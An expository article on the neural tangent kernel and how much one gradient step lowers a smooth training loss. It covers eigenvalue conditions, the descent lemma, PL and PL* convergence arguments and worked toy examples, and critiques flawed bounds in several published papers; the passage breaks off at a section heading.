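# How much one gradient step lowers a smooth training loss: the neural tangent kernel argument and its limits

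## Background: training loss, gradient steps and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as an image, and a long list θ of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and returns an output. Training means choosing θ so that the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the parameters a little way in the direction in which the loss, a measure of error, falls fastest. The loss is a complicated function of the parameters, so it is hard to tell in advance how far one step will lower it, or whether repeated steps will bring it near its minimum. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) shows that both questions become tractable when the network's layers are very wide, because a single matrix that hardly changes during training then determines how fast the outputs move.

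### The loss as a function of outputs and of parameters

Suppose the training set has N inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N, and the network returns one number for each input. These numbers form the output vector u, with uᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ). The loss L sums an error over the examples. For the squared loss, L = ½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)². Some authors, including Jacot and colleagues, average over the examples instead, which puts a factor of 1/N in the formulas below.

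L depends on u, and u depends on θ, so we can study the loss as a function of either. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The squared loss is convex in u, with its lowest point at u = y, but it is usually not convex in θ.

A toy network with three parameters shows this. Let f(x; a, b, c) = abx + c, which has one hidden neuron and no activation function, and let the training set be the input 1 with target 2 and the input −1 with target −1. The parameters (1, 1.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1.5, 0.5) both fit the two examples exactly, so the loss is zero at each. At their midpoint, (0, 0, 0.5), both outputs equal 0.5 and the loss is 2.25. The line joining the two perfect fits stays at height zero, below the graph of the loss between them. The remaining definitions use the same network.

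### Gradient steps, the Jacobian and the kernel

The gradient ∇L is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. A gradient step replaces θ by

θ − η∇L(θ),

where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. If η shrinks while the number of steps grows to match, the path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve that solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This limit is gradient flow. The clock here follows the lecture notes *Optimization* (2024), in which each step advances time by η.

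Two more definitions separate the loss's contribution to the gradient from the network's. The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs; for the squared loss, g = u − y. The Jacobian J is a table with one row per example and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that example's output changes with that parameter. By the chain rule, ∇L(θ) = Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

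The neural tangent kernel (NTK) takes two inputs and returns the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The value is large and positive when parameter changes that raise the output at one input also raise it at the other. The kernel matrix K = JJᵀ is the N × N table of these values for all pairs of training inputs.

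In the toy network at a = b = 1 and c = 0, the outputs are (1, −1), the loss is 0.5 and g = (−1, 0). The parameter gradients at the two inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). K therefore has diagonal entries of 3 and off-diagonal entries of −1.

The motion of the outputs under gradient flow now takes one line:

du/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀg = −Kg.

Each output changes at a rate equal to minus a weighted sum of the loss gradients at all the training examples, with kernel values as the weights. In the toy example, −Kg = (3, −1). The first output rises from 1 towards its target of 2. The second output starts at its target but moves away from it at a third of the speed, because the two examples share parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the same equation with an extra factor of η on the right-hand side, because they measure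 time in steps.

One more use of the chain rule gives the speed at which the loss falls:

dL/dt = gᵀ du/dt = −gᵀKg.

The right-hand side equals −‖Jᵀg‖², minus the squared length of the parameter gradient, so the loss never rises under gradient flow. How fast it falls depends on the size of the output gradient g and on how strongly K acts in the direction of g. In the toy example, the loss initially falls at rate 3. Both identities require only that the derivatives exist, so they hold for networks of any width and for non-convex losses. However, K depends on θ and changes during training.

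### Eigenvalues and positive definiteness

An eigenvector of K is a nonzero vector v that K merely stretches, so that Kv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. The toy matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (4, −4), so its eigenvalues are λmin = 2 and λmax = 4. For a symmetric matrix such as K, these two numbers bracket every direction:

λmin‖v‖² ≤ vᵀKv ≤ λmax‖v‖² for every v.

With v = g = (−1, 0) the middle term is 3, which does lie between 2 and 4.

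A symmetric matrix is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive, and positive semidefinite if none is negative. Every kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, since vᵀJJᵀv = ‖Jᵀv‖² cannot be negative, but it need not be positive definite. For example, removing the parameter c from the toy network leaves f = abx, whose kernel matrix at a = b = 1 has eigenvalues 0 and 4. The zero eigenvalue has eigenvector (1, 1) because this smaller network always gives opposite outputs at 1 and −1, so it cannot raise both together. If g points in that direction, then Kg = 0 and training stops with the error still there. Garrigos and Gower (2023) note in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that λmin > 0 requires at least as many parameters as examples. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the smaller network has two of each and still has a zero eigenvalue.

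When λmin is positive, gᵀKg is at least λmin‖g‖², and the loss keeps falling until g = 0. If the loss is convex in the outputs, g = 0 only at a global minimum. For the squared loss, ‖g‖² = 2L, so dL/dt ≤ −2λmin L. As long as λmin stays above some fixed μ > 0, the loss after time t is at most e^(−2μt) times its starting value. This is why *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix as the quantity that controls the convergence of gradient flow.

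The eigenvalues can differ widely. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 handwritten MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Under a constant kernel and squared loss, the error along each eigenvector shrinks like e^(−λt), so halving it takes about 15 units of time along the first eigenvector and about 640 along the second. The bound that uses λmin applies the slowest rate to every direction, so most of the loss may disappear much sooner than the bound implies.

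### Bounded kernels and smooth losses

A kernel is bounded if some constant ζ exceeds all its values. *Nonparametric Teaching of Implicit Neural Representations* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes such a constant to bound how much the training loss falls. A bound on the diagonal entries of K also limits its largest eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to the sum of the diagonal, so λmax ≤ Nζ. In the toy example, ζ = 3 gives λmax ≤ 6, and the true value is 4. Bounding the entries from above does not keep λmin above zero. With c removed, all the entries are at most 2 and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

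A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the distance its input moves. The activation function ReLU, max(0, z), is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. The function z² is not Lipschitz continuous on the whole real line, because its change over an interval of length 1 grows without limit as z increases. It changes by 21 between 10 and 11, and by 201 between 100 and 101.

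A function is Lipschitz-smooth with constant β if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The function 3z² has gradient 6z, so β = 6. ReLU is not Lipschitz-smooth, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Between −0.001 and 0.001 the slope changes by 500 times the distance, and this multiple grows without limit as the two points move closer to zero. For a convex function with second derivatives, β is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix, so it limits how sharply the function can curve.

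The squared loss has gradient u − y with respect to the outputs, so it is smooth in the outputs with β = 1 for any network, but there may be no β for which it is smooth in the parameters. In the toy example, the second derivative of L with respect to a is 2b², which grows without limit as b grows. The kernel argument needs smoothness only in the outputs, and K accounts for how the outputs depend on the parameters.

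### What happens at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They drew all parameters at random from the standard normal distribution and divided the weighted sum entering each neuron by the square root of the previous layer's width (its number of neurons). This division keeps the sum about the same size as the width grows. For example, a sum of 10,000 random terms of size 1 typically has size about 100, and dividing by √10,000 brings it back to about 1.

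Their first theorem concerns the start of training. If the activation function σ is Lipschitz continuous, then as the hidden widths go to infinity the NTK at initialisation converges in probability to a deterministic kernel. Two random draws of a very wide network thus have almost the same kernel. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the initial parameters, and one can compute it layer by layer. Write n₀ for the number of input coordinates and τ for the scale of the bias terms, the constants that each neuron adds. The recursion starts from Θ₁ = Σ₁ = xᵀx′/n₀ + τ² and continues with

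Σₗ₊₁ = E[σ(h)σ(h′)] + τ²,

Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ · E[σ′(h)σ′(h′)] + Σₗ₊₁.

Here E is an average over a pair of Gaussian variables h and h′ whose covariances are the values of Σₗ at the two inputs. In the formula for Θₗ₊₁, the term Σₗ₊₁ comes from the last layer's parameters, and the product comes from those of all the layers below.

The second theorem covers the rest of training, under gradient flow. It requires a stronger assumption about σ, which must have a bounded second derivative as well as be Lipschitz continuous. The size of the output gradient, integrated over training time, must also stay bounded as the width grows. This condition holds for the squared loss. Under these assumptions, the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit, uniformly over any fixed interval of training time. The proofs take the widths to infinity one layer at a time.

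ReLU meets the first theorem's condition but not the second's. Jacot and colleagues remark that their smoothness assumptions simplify the proofs and do not seem strictly necessary, and they used ReLU in their experiments. They trained networks of widths 500 and 10,000 from ten random initialisations each. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly inflated in the narrower networks and had barely changed in the wider ones. Later work extended the theory. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) credits Arora and colleagues (2019) with the limit for ReLU, and *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) credits Yang (2020) with extending the result at initialisation to more general architectures.

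Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, give an example in which one can see both theorems at work. Take one hidden layer of m neurons and a single input number x:

f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵢ. The slope of f with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m. Summing the squared slopes gives the kernel value K(x, x) = (x²/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx)². This is an average over m random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as m grows. Each weight affects only its own neuron, so the second derivatives of f form a diagonal matrix with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. The norm of this matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which shrinks like 1/√m. A network with tiny second derivatives is nearly linear in its parameters, so its gradients, and hence its kernel, barely change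 as the parameters move.

The tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. In a wide network, the kernel stays constant during training because the model's second derivatives vanish over the whole region the parameters move through. A common explanation is that the parameters hardly move, but Liu and colleagues object that this depends on how one measures the movement. Each of the m weights moves by about 1/√m, so the whole parameter vector moves a distance that does not shrink with width. For example, if 10,000 weights each move by 0.01, the vector moves by 1.

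The same analysis shows when the kernel does not stay constant. Applying a non-linear function φ to the final output f multiplies the kernel value K(x, x) by φ′(f)², which changes with the output at any width. To keep the kernel constant for a classifier, the function that turns its final output into a probability must therefore be treated as part of the loss, not the network. A narrow layer in the middle of the network also generally prevents the kernel from staying constant.

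According to the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a network with a constant kernel does not learn features, meaning new internal representations of the data, because nothing that happens inside it during training affects how its outputs evolve. Researchers still dispute whether large width must lead to this result. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) challenges the claim that it must, based partly on a theorem that the activations in the last hidden layer need not stay constant.

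### What a proof for real training must add

Real training uses finite steps and networks of finite width, so a proof that covers it needs three things that are missing from the analysis of gradient flow at infinite width.

The step size must be limited because the identity dL/dt = −gᵀKg gives only the initial rate at which the loss falls. In the toy example, a step with η = 0.1 would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.2 if the rate stayed at 3, but the actual loss after the step is about 0.244. With η = 1, the step overshoots and the loss rises to 6.5. For wide networks with squared loss, Lee and colleagues prove convergence when η, suitably scaled for width, is below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix. For other smooth losses, the limit must also depend on β.

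The proof also requires a positive lower bound on λmin. The theorem on initialisation gives a limiting kernel but does not guarantee that its matrix is positive definite on a given training set. If the same input appears twice with different targets, K has two identical rows and λmin is zero at every width. Jacot and colleagues prove that the limiting kernel's matrix is positive definite when the inputs are distinct and have length 1 and the activation function is not a polynomial.

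The last requirement is to limit how much the kernel changes during training, since a matrix that is positive definite at the start may not stay so. The toy kernel is positive definite at a = b = 1. At (0, 0, 0.5), the midpoint between the two perfect fits, one of its eigenvalues is zero, the parameter gradient vanishes, and gradient descent would stay there with a loss of 2.25. Large width prevents the kernel from changing this much. In the setting of their convergence theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that the kernel matrix moves by at most a constant times 1/√width throughout training. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the measured movement shrank faster than that as width increased, roughly as 1/width. A convergence proof can tolerate much more movement than this. Liu and colleagues stress that the kernel need not be nearly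 constant, provided that its smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive level throughout the region that the parameters cross.

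## Deriving the one-step bound

The simplest case to bound is a model whose kernel never changes. Such a model is linear in its parameters, so the gradient step θ′ = θ − ηJᵀg moves the outputs by exactly −ηJJᵀg, and the new outputs are

u′ = u − ηKg.

The loss at u′ then depends only on K, g, η and the loss as a function of the outputs. In a real network, the Jacobian changes during the step, which adds an error to this formula. That error is easier to handle after the fixed-kernel case.

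### The bound for a fixed kernel

Suppose L is Lipschitz-smooth in the outputs with constant β. Then for any two output vectors u and v,

L(v) ≤ L(u) + gᵀ(v − u) + (β/2)‖v − u‖²,

where g is the gradient at u. This inequality is the descent lemma. To prove it, move from u to v in a straight line. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βs‖v − u‖, so the slope of the loss along the line is at most gᵀ(v − u) + βs‖v − u‖². Averaging over s from 0 to 1 turns s into ½ and gives the result. The proof does not use convexity.

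Now put v = u′, so that v − u = −ηKg:

L(u′) ≤ L(u) − η gᵀKg + (βη²/2) gᵀK²g.

The term −η gᵀKg is the fall in loss that would follow if the initial rate lasted for the whole step. The last term limits how much of that fall the step can lose through curvature. K² has the same eigenvectors as K, with squared eigenvalues, and λ² ≤ λmaxλ for every eigenvalue λ of K. Hence gᵀK²g ≤ λmax gᵀKg, and

L(u′) ≤ L(u) − η(1 − ηβλmax/2) gᵀKg.

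If η < 2/(βλmax), the factor in brackets is positive. Replacing gᵀKg by the smaller quantity λmin‖g‖² then weakens the bound but keeps it true:

L(u′) ≤ L(u) − η(1 − ηβλmax/2) λmin‖g‖².

The gᵀKg bound depends on the direction of g, whereas the λmin bound needs only its length.

For an example, take two training examples with

K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]],

whose eigenvalues are 1.8, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 0.2, with eigenvector (1, −1). The large off-diagonal entry means that the examples are similar, so a step that raises one output raises the other almost as much. Let the loss be ½‖r‖², where r = u − y is the residual. Then g = r and β = 1. Start from r = (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5, and take a step with η = 0.5. Since Kr = (1, 0.8), the new residual is (0.5, −0.4) and the loss falls to 0.205.

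In both bounds, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.5 × 1.8/2 = 0.55, and gᵀKg = 1. The gᵀKg bound is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.225, and the λmin bound is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.445. The descent lemma is exact for the squared loss, so the gᵀKg bound exceeds the true value by 0.02 only because it replaces gᵀK²g = 1.64 with 1.8. Nearly all the slack in the λmin bound comes from using λmin. Half of the squared length of r lies along (1, 1), where the error falls fast, but the λmin bound treats all of it as if it lay along (1, −1).

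### What each assumption contributes

Smoothness and λmax together limit the step size. The quantity η(1 − ηβλmax/2) peaks at η = 1/(βλmax) and falls to zero at η = 2/(βλmax), beyond which the bound no longer guarantees any decrease. This limit is sharp for the squared loss, because a step multiplies the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. In the example, the part along (1, 1) is multiplied by 1 − 1.8η. When η exceeds 2/1.8 ≈ 1.11, this factor is below −1, so that part of the residual changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

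A decrease in the loss after one step is poor evidence that the step size is safe, because the error can grow in one direction while the total loss falls. With η = 1.2, the loss in the example first falls from 0.5 to 0.481 because the error along (1, −1) shrinks by more than the error along (1, 1) grows. The loss then rises to 0.536 after the second step and to about 4.9 after the tenth.

An upper bound ζ on the kernel's values is enough to set a safe step size, because λmax ≤ Nζ. Here ζ = 1, so the rule η < 2/(βNζ) allows step sizes below 1, which is slightly less than the true limit. If the loss is summed over N examples, the maximum step size under this rule shrinks as the training set grows. For a squared loss averaged over the examples, β is 1/N and the rule becomes η < 2/ζ.

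The bound also needs λmin, because neither β nor λmax ensures that the loss falls at all. If the off-diagonal entries of K change from 0.8 to 1, its eigenvalues become 2 and 0. From r = (1, 0), a step with η = 0.5 then leads to r = (0.5, −0.5) and halves the loss to 0.25. Now Kr = 0, so no later step changes anything. The gᵀKg bound is still correct, but it guarantees a decrease of zero, which a positive λmin would rule out while the loss is above zero.

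### Chaining the steps

A bound on one step gives a rate of convergence only if the guaranteed decrease stays in proportion to the remaining loss. Since gᵀKg is the squared length of the parameter gradient ∇L(θ), this requires that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is still large. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality states exactly this. For some μ > 0 and all θ,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*),

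where L* is the smallest value of the loss. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, credit Boris Polyak with introducing the inequality in 1963 and proving that gradient descent then converges at a geometric rate. Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in the same year.

In the kernel setting, μ has two factors. The kernel gives ½‖∇L‖² = ½gᵀKg ≥ ½λmin‖g‖². The loss must then satisfy a PL inequality of its own as a function of the outputs, ½‖g‖² ≥ α(L − L*) for some α > 0. For the squared loss, ½‖g‖² equals L, so α = 1 and L* = 0. In general μ = αλmin, and the one-step bound becomes

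L(u′) − L* ≤ [1 − 2ηαλmin(1 − ηβλmax/2)] (L(u) − L*).

At the best step size, η = 1/(βλmax), the factor in square brackets is 1 − αλmin/(βλmax). For the squared loss this is 1 − λmin/λmax, so the guaranteed rate depends only on the ratio λmax/λmin, the condition number of K. The bound also assumes that the loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant α, which smoothness does not guarantee. Karimi and colleagues point out that the logistic loss of a linear model satisfies the inequality on bounded sets but not everywhere.

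In the example the condition number is 9. With η = 0.5 the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.89, and multiplying the initial loss of 0.5 by this factor gives the bound of 0.445 found above. Over t steps the bound is 0.5 × 0.89ᵗ, while the actual loss is 0.25(0.01ᵗ + 0.81ᵗ). After ten steps the loss is 0.030 and the bound is 0.156. The loss falls below a hundredth of its starting value after 19 steps, but the bound guarantees this only after 40.

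Some of this gap remains even when the whole error lies along the slow eigenvector. There the loss shrinks by the factor (1 − 0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.81, while the bound gives 0.89. The bound estimates progress from λmin and overshoot from λmax, although no single direction has both eigenvalues.

The PL inequality does not require convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, never exceeds 8, so with a step size of 1/8, each step reduces the gap to the minimum by at least one part in 256. The inequality does imply that every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum, though there may be many. Karimi and colleagues also compare its strength with that of six other conditions used to prove geometric convergence. Only quadratic growth is weaker, and it allows local minima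 that are not global.

For training on random batches with a constant step size, Karimi and colleagues prove geometric convergence only down to an error floor proportional to the step size, because gradients from different batches differ even at the minimum. If the network can fit every example exactly, every example's gradient vanishes at the solution and the floor disappears. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove that the expected loss then converges geometrically if the steps are small enough. For batches of one example, the step-size limit shrinks as 1/N² when the other constants stay fixed.

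### PL*: the condition on a region

A neural network rarely satisfies the PL inequality for all parameters. In the network f = abx + c from the background section, the parameter gradient vanishes at (0, 0, 0.5), where the loss is 2.25, so no positive μ works there. Gradient descent only needs the inequality along its own path, though, and Liu and colleagues therefore define a local version, PL*. A nonnegative loss satisfies PL* on a set of parameters S if

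½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ) for every θ in S.

Their opening definition of PL* omits the ½, but their theorems use it. For the squared loss L = ½‖r‖², we have ½‖∇L‖² = ½rᵀKr ≥ ½λmin‖r‖² = λmin L, so if λmin ≥ μ throughout S, then PL* holds there with constant μ.

PL* also differs from the PL inequality in having L on the right-hand side instead of L − L*. The linear model with the earlier kernel, whose entries all equal 1, satisfies the ordinary PL inequality with μ = 2, the kernel's nonzero eigenvalue, because from r = (1, 0) it reaches its lowest possible loss, L* = 0.25. It fails PL* because the gradient vanishes at that loss. A positive λmin gives PL*, which rules out getting stuck at a positive loss.

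Liu and colleagues prove a partial converse. If λmin is zero at some point, PL* fails there for targets that make the residual an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, though it may hold for other targets. With fewer parameters than examples, λmin is zero everywhere, so the condition it provides is trivial, as *Fit without fear* (2021) notes.

When there are more parameters than examples, one can estimate the dimension of the bad set. An N × P Jacobian, where P is the number of parameters, generically loses full rank on a set with P − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. The network abx + c has three parameters and two examples, so the bad set should be a line in three-dimensional space. Its kernel eigenvalues at the inputs 1 and −1 are 2 and 2(a² + b²), so λmin is zero exactly on the line a = b = 0. For any μ up to 2, PL* holds outside a cylinder of radius √(μ/2) around that line.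 This dimension count is only a heuristic. Without c, it gives a bad set one dimension smaller than the parameter space, but λmin is zero everywhere.

To turn PL* into a convergence proof, one must show that gradient descent stays in the region where the condition holds. Liu and colleagues do so for a ball around the starting point with radius

R = 2√λmax ‖r₀‖/μ,

where r₀ is the initial residual and λmax is now an upper bound over the whole ball. The proof goes by induction. A step has length η‖Jᵀr‖, which is at most η√λmax‖r‖. As long as the path has stayed inside the ball, the loss has shrunk by a factor of at least 1 − ημ per step, and the residual by the square root of that. The step lengths therefore lie below a geometric series whose sum is at most R, so the next step cannot leave the ball either. It follows that the ball contains a perfect fit and that gradient descent converges to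 one.

For the 2 × 2 example with its kernel fixed, μ = 0.2 and R is about 13.4. The parameters travel a distance of √(rᵀK⁻¹r) ≈ 1.67 from start to solution, so the ball's radius is about eight times larger than it needs to be. The proof applies to a real network only if the network's kernel stays positive definite throughout this ball.

For networks that can nearly, but not exactly, fit their data, Liu and colleagues require the condition only where the loss is at least some ε. The same argument then shows that the loss falls geometrically until it drops below ε.

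### Letting the kernel move

In a network that is not linear in its parameters, the outputs after a step are

u(θ′) = u − ηKg + e,

where the error e comes from the network's second derivatives. Let γ be a bound on the network's curvature: along any direction of unit length in parameter space, the vector of second derivatives of the N outputs has length at most γ. Taylor's theorem then gives ‖e‖ ≤ (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². The step has squared length η²gᵀKg, so

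‖e‖ ≤ (γ/2) η² gᵀKg.

The error is proportional to η², so small steps follow the kernel's prediction even in a narrow network. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* shows that γ is also small in wide networks with a linear output layer, shrinking roughly as 1/√width.

To find the effect on the loss, put u(θ′) into the descent lemma. The error enters once through gᵀe, which is at most ‖g‖‖e‖, and again through the squared distance that the outputs move. Writing q for gᵀKg and collecting terms gives

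L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − ηq [1 − (η/2)(β(√λmax + ηγ√q/2)² + γ‖g‖)].

With γ = 0 this is the fixed-kernel bound. When γ > 0, the only change to leading order in η is that βλmax becomes βλmax + γ‖g‖. The network's curvature therefore weakens the bound most at the start of training, when the output gradient is usually large, and has little effect near a perfect fit.

If a network has the kernel, residual and step size of the example, and γ = 0.1, the error e has length at most 0.0125. The new residual is then within 0.0125 of (0.5, −0.4), and the loss is at most 0.213 instead of exactly 0.205. The general formulas are a little looser. The gᵀKg bound rises from 0.225 to 0.246, and the λmin bound from 0.445 to 0.449. With γ = 2, the factor in square brackets is negative, so the formula no longer guarantees that a step with η = 0.5 lowers the loss.

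One can reach the same conclusion by treating the loss as a function of the parameters from the start. Its second-derivative matrix is

JᵀBJ + Σᵢ gᵢHᵢ,

where B holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs and Hᵢ those of the i-th output with respect to the parameters. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the sharpness. The first part contributes at most βλmax, because JᵀJ and K have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the second contributes at most γ‖g‖. If S is an upper bound on βλmax + γ‖g‖ along the whole step, the descent lemma in parameter space gives

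L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηS/2) gᵀKg.

This has the form of the fixed-kernel bound, with S in place of βλmax. Liu and colleagues use the same split for the squared loss and get the step-size limit η ≤ 1/(λmax + γ‖r₀‖) in their convergence theorem. The parameter-space version is simpler, but it requires bounds on λmax and ‖g‖ everywhere between θ and θ′, while the first version requires them only at θ.

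Many steps demand much more of γ than one step does, because the kernel's own change accumulates. Over a distance R the Jacobian changes by at most γR, so K changes by at most 2√λmax γR if λmax bounds the kernel throughout the ball. No eigenvalue of K can move further than this. If λmin starts at λ₀, it therefore stays above μ as long as 2√λmax γR ≤ λ₀ − μ. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this condition that uses the largest second-derivative norm of any single output, multiplied by √N. Substituting the radius R from the convergence proof gives

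γ ≤ μ(λ₀ − μ)/(4λmax‖r₀‖).

The right-hand side is largest when μ = λ₀/2. In the example, where λ₀ = 0.2, this gives γ ≤ 0.0014 if λmax stays at or below 1.8. A curvature of γ = 0.1 barely changed the one-step bound, but it is about 70 times too large for this convergence proof. The network may still train well, because the proof allows for the worst possible kernel drift over a ball that is larger than necessary. The permitted γ also falls with the square of λ₀.

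### Smooth in the outputs, not in the parameters

As noted earlier, the squared loss of the network abx + c has no smoothness constant that holds for all parameters. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for two-layer linear networks, which compute a product of two weight matrices. Even if the loss is strongly convex and smooth as a function of the product, it has no finite smoothness constant and no positive PL constant that hold for all values of the two matrices, unless setting all the weights to zero minimises it.

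Their smallest example has one training example, two parameters and the loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)². The output is u = x₁x₂, and the loss is smooth in u with β = 1. The kernel is the single number x₁² + x₂², which is also the local PL constant. It is zero at the origin, where the gradient is also zero but the loss is 0.5.

The kernel also grows without limit away from the origin, and the sharpness grows with it. At x₁ = x₂ = s with s ≥ 1, the sharpness is 3s² − 1. (The general formula that Xu and colleagues print for the sharpness omits a factor of 4.) The bound from the previous subsection is exact here, since βλmax = 2s², the output gradient is s² − 1 and γ = 1. At s = 1.1, the sharpness is 2.63, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.022 to 0.013. At s = 10, the sharpness is 299, and a step with the same η takes both parameters to −89 and raises the loss from about 4,900 to about 31 million.

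Sharpness can also be high where the error is zero. The point (10, 0.1) fits the target exactly, so g = 0, but the kernel and the sharpness there are both 100.01. No step size is safe for all starting points, so a convergence proof has to show that the path stays where the constants are acceptable.

Xu and colleagues give such a proof for their linear networks, using local versions of the descent lemma and the PL inequality. Their local smoothness constant has the same structure as S above, with one term that scales the smoothness of the original loss by the size of the weights and others that vanish as the loss goes to zero. They keep the local PL constant away from zero by using the imbalance between the layers, which gradient descent changes only slowly, so they do not need a very wide network.

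In the two-parameter example, the imbalance is x₁² − x₂². Gradient flow keeps it constant, and a gradient step multiplies it by 1 − η²g². The kernel x₁² + x₂² is at least |x₁² − x₂²|, so a network that starts at (2, 0) keeps a kernel of at least 4 under gradient flow. A network that starts at (0.1, −0.1) has zero imbalance, so this lower bound is zero. Under gradient flow it converges to the origin, where the loss stays at 0.5.

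### Physics-based losses and changing weights

A result on networks that solve differential equations shows how much the choice of bound can affect the permitted step size. A physics-informed neural network takes a position in space or time and returns an approximate solution of the equation there. The entries of its residual vector r measure the network's error in satisfying the equation at some points and the boundary conditions at others. Training minimises a weighted loss ½rᵀΛr, where Λ is a positive definite matrix of weights. A popular method recomputes Λ from the kernel matrix during training so that both kinds of error shrink at similar rates.

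Hirsch and Pichi (2025), in *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights*, ask whether gradient descent still converges when the weights keep changing. They assume that the eigenvalues of K stay between kmin and kmax, that those of Λ stay between ℓmin and ℓmax, and that the unweighted loss ½‖r‖² has smoothness constant S in the parameters. Their first theorem states that the average of ‖r‖² over T steps falls at least as fast as 1/T, if

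η ≤ 2kminℓmin/(S kmaxℓmax²).

The permitted step thus shrinks as the condition numbers of K and Λ grow, and Hirsch and Pichi acknowledge that it may have to be very small. In the 2 × 2 example, where S = 1.8, setting Λ to the identity matrix gives a limit of 0.123. The true limit is 1.11, which is larger by a factor of nine, the condition number of K. The limit is too small because Hirsch and Pichi replace the progress term by its worst case, which involves kmin, and the overshoot term by its own worst case, which involves kmax, before comparing them. The derivation for a fixed kernel keeps gᵀKg as a common factor of both terms, so λmin affects the rate but not the step-size limit.

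The proof also contains an error when the weights are unequal. The step uses the gradient of the weighted loss, but the theorem bounds the unweighted loss, whose initial rate of decrease is rᵀKΛr. Hirsch and Pichi bound this rate below by kminℓmin‖r‖², which holds when KΛ is symmetric. KΛ generally isn't symmetric, and the rate can be negative. With the K of the example, weights of 1 and 10, and r = (−4.4, 1), the rate is −9.36, so every small step increases the unweighted loss and the theorem's inequality fails at T = 1. The same can happen with the kernel-based weights. For K = [[1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.1]], with one point for the equation and one for the boundary, the method sets the weights to 1.1 and 11, and r = (1, −1) gives a rate of −1.43.

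Tracking the weighted loss ½rᵀΛr, which the step actually descends, removes the difficulty. For fixed weights, this loss is smooth in the outputs with β = ℓmax, its output gradient is g = Λr, and gᵀKg cannot be negative, so the one-step bound applies unchanged. Hirsch and Pichi have a second result that does not depend on the faulty step. If the weights change rarely enough, under a rule that limits the total increase in loss from these changes, any η below 2/S suffices, where S is now the smoothness constant of the weighted loss. This result needs no lower bound on the eigenvalues of K, but it guarantees only that the average squared gradient goes to zero, which can happen while the residual is still large.

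## A published bound that assumes only an upper limit on the kernel, and where its proof fails

The one-step bound uses an upper limit on the kernel to find a safe step size, and it uses a positive λmin to guarantee progress. A series of papers on nonparametric teaching states a bound whose only kernel constant is the upper limit. Chen Zhang and colleagues gave it in 2024 for networks that store signals such as images. *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) states it for networks that process graphs, and *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states it for networks with attention, the mechanism transformers use to weigh the parts of a sequence against each other. The bound is false as stated, but its assumptions support a weaker one.

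### Teaching by choosing examples

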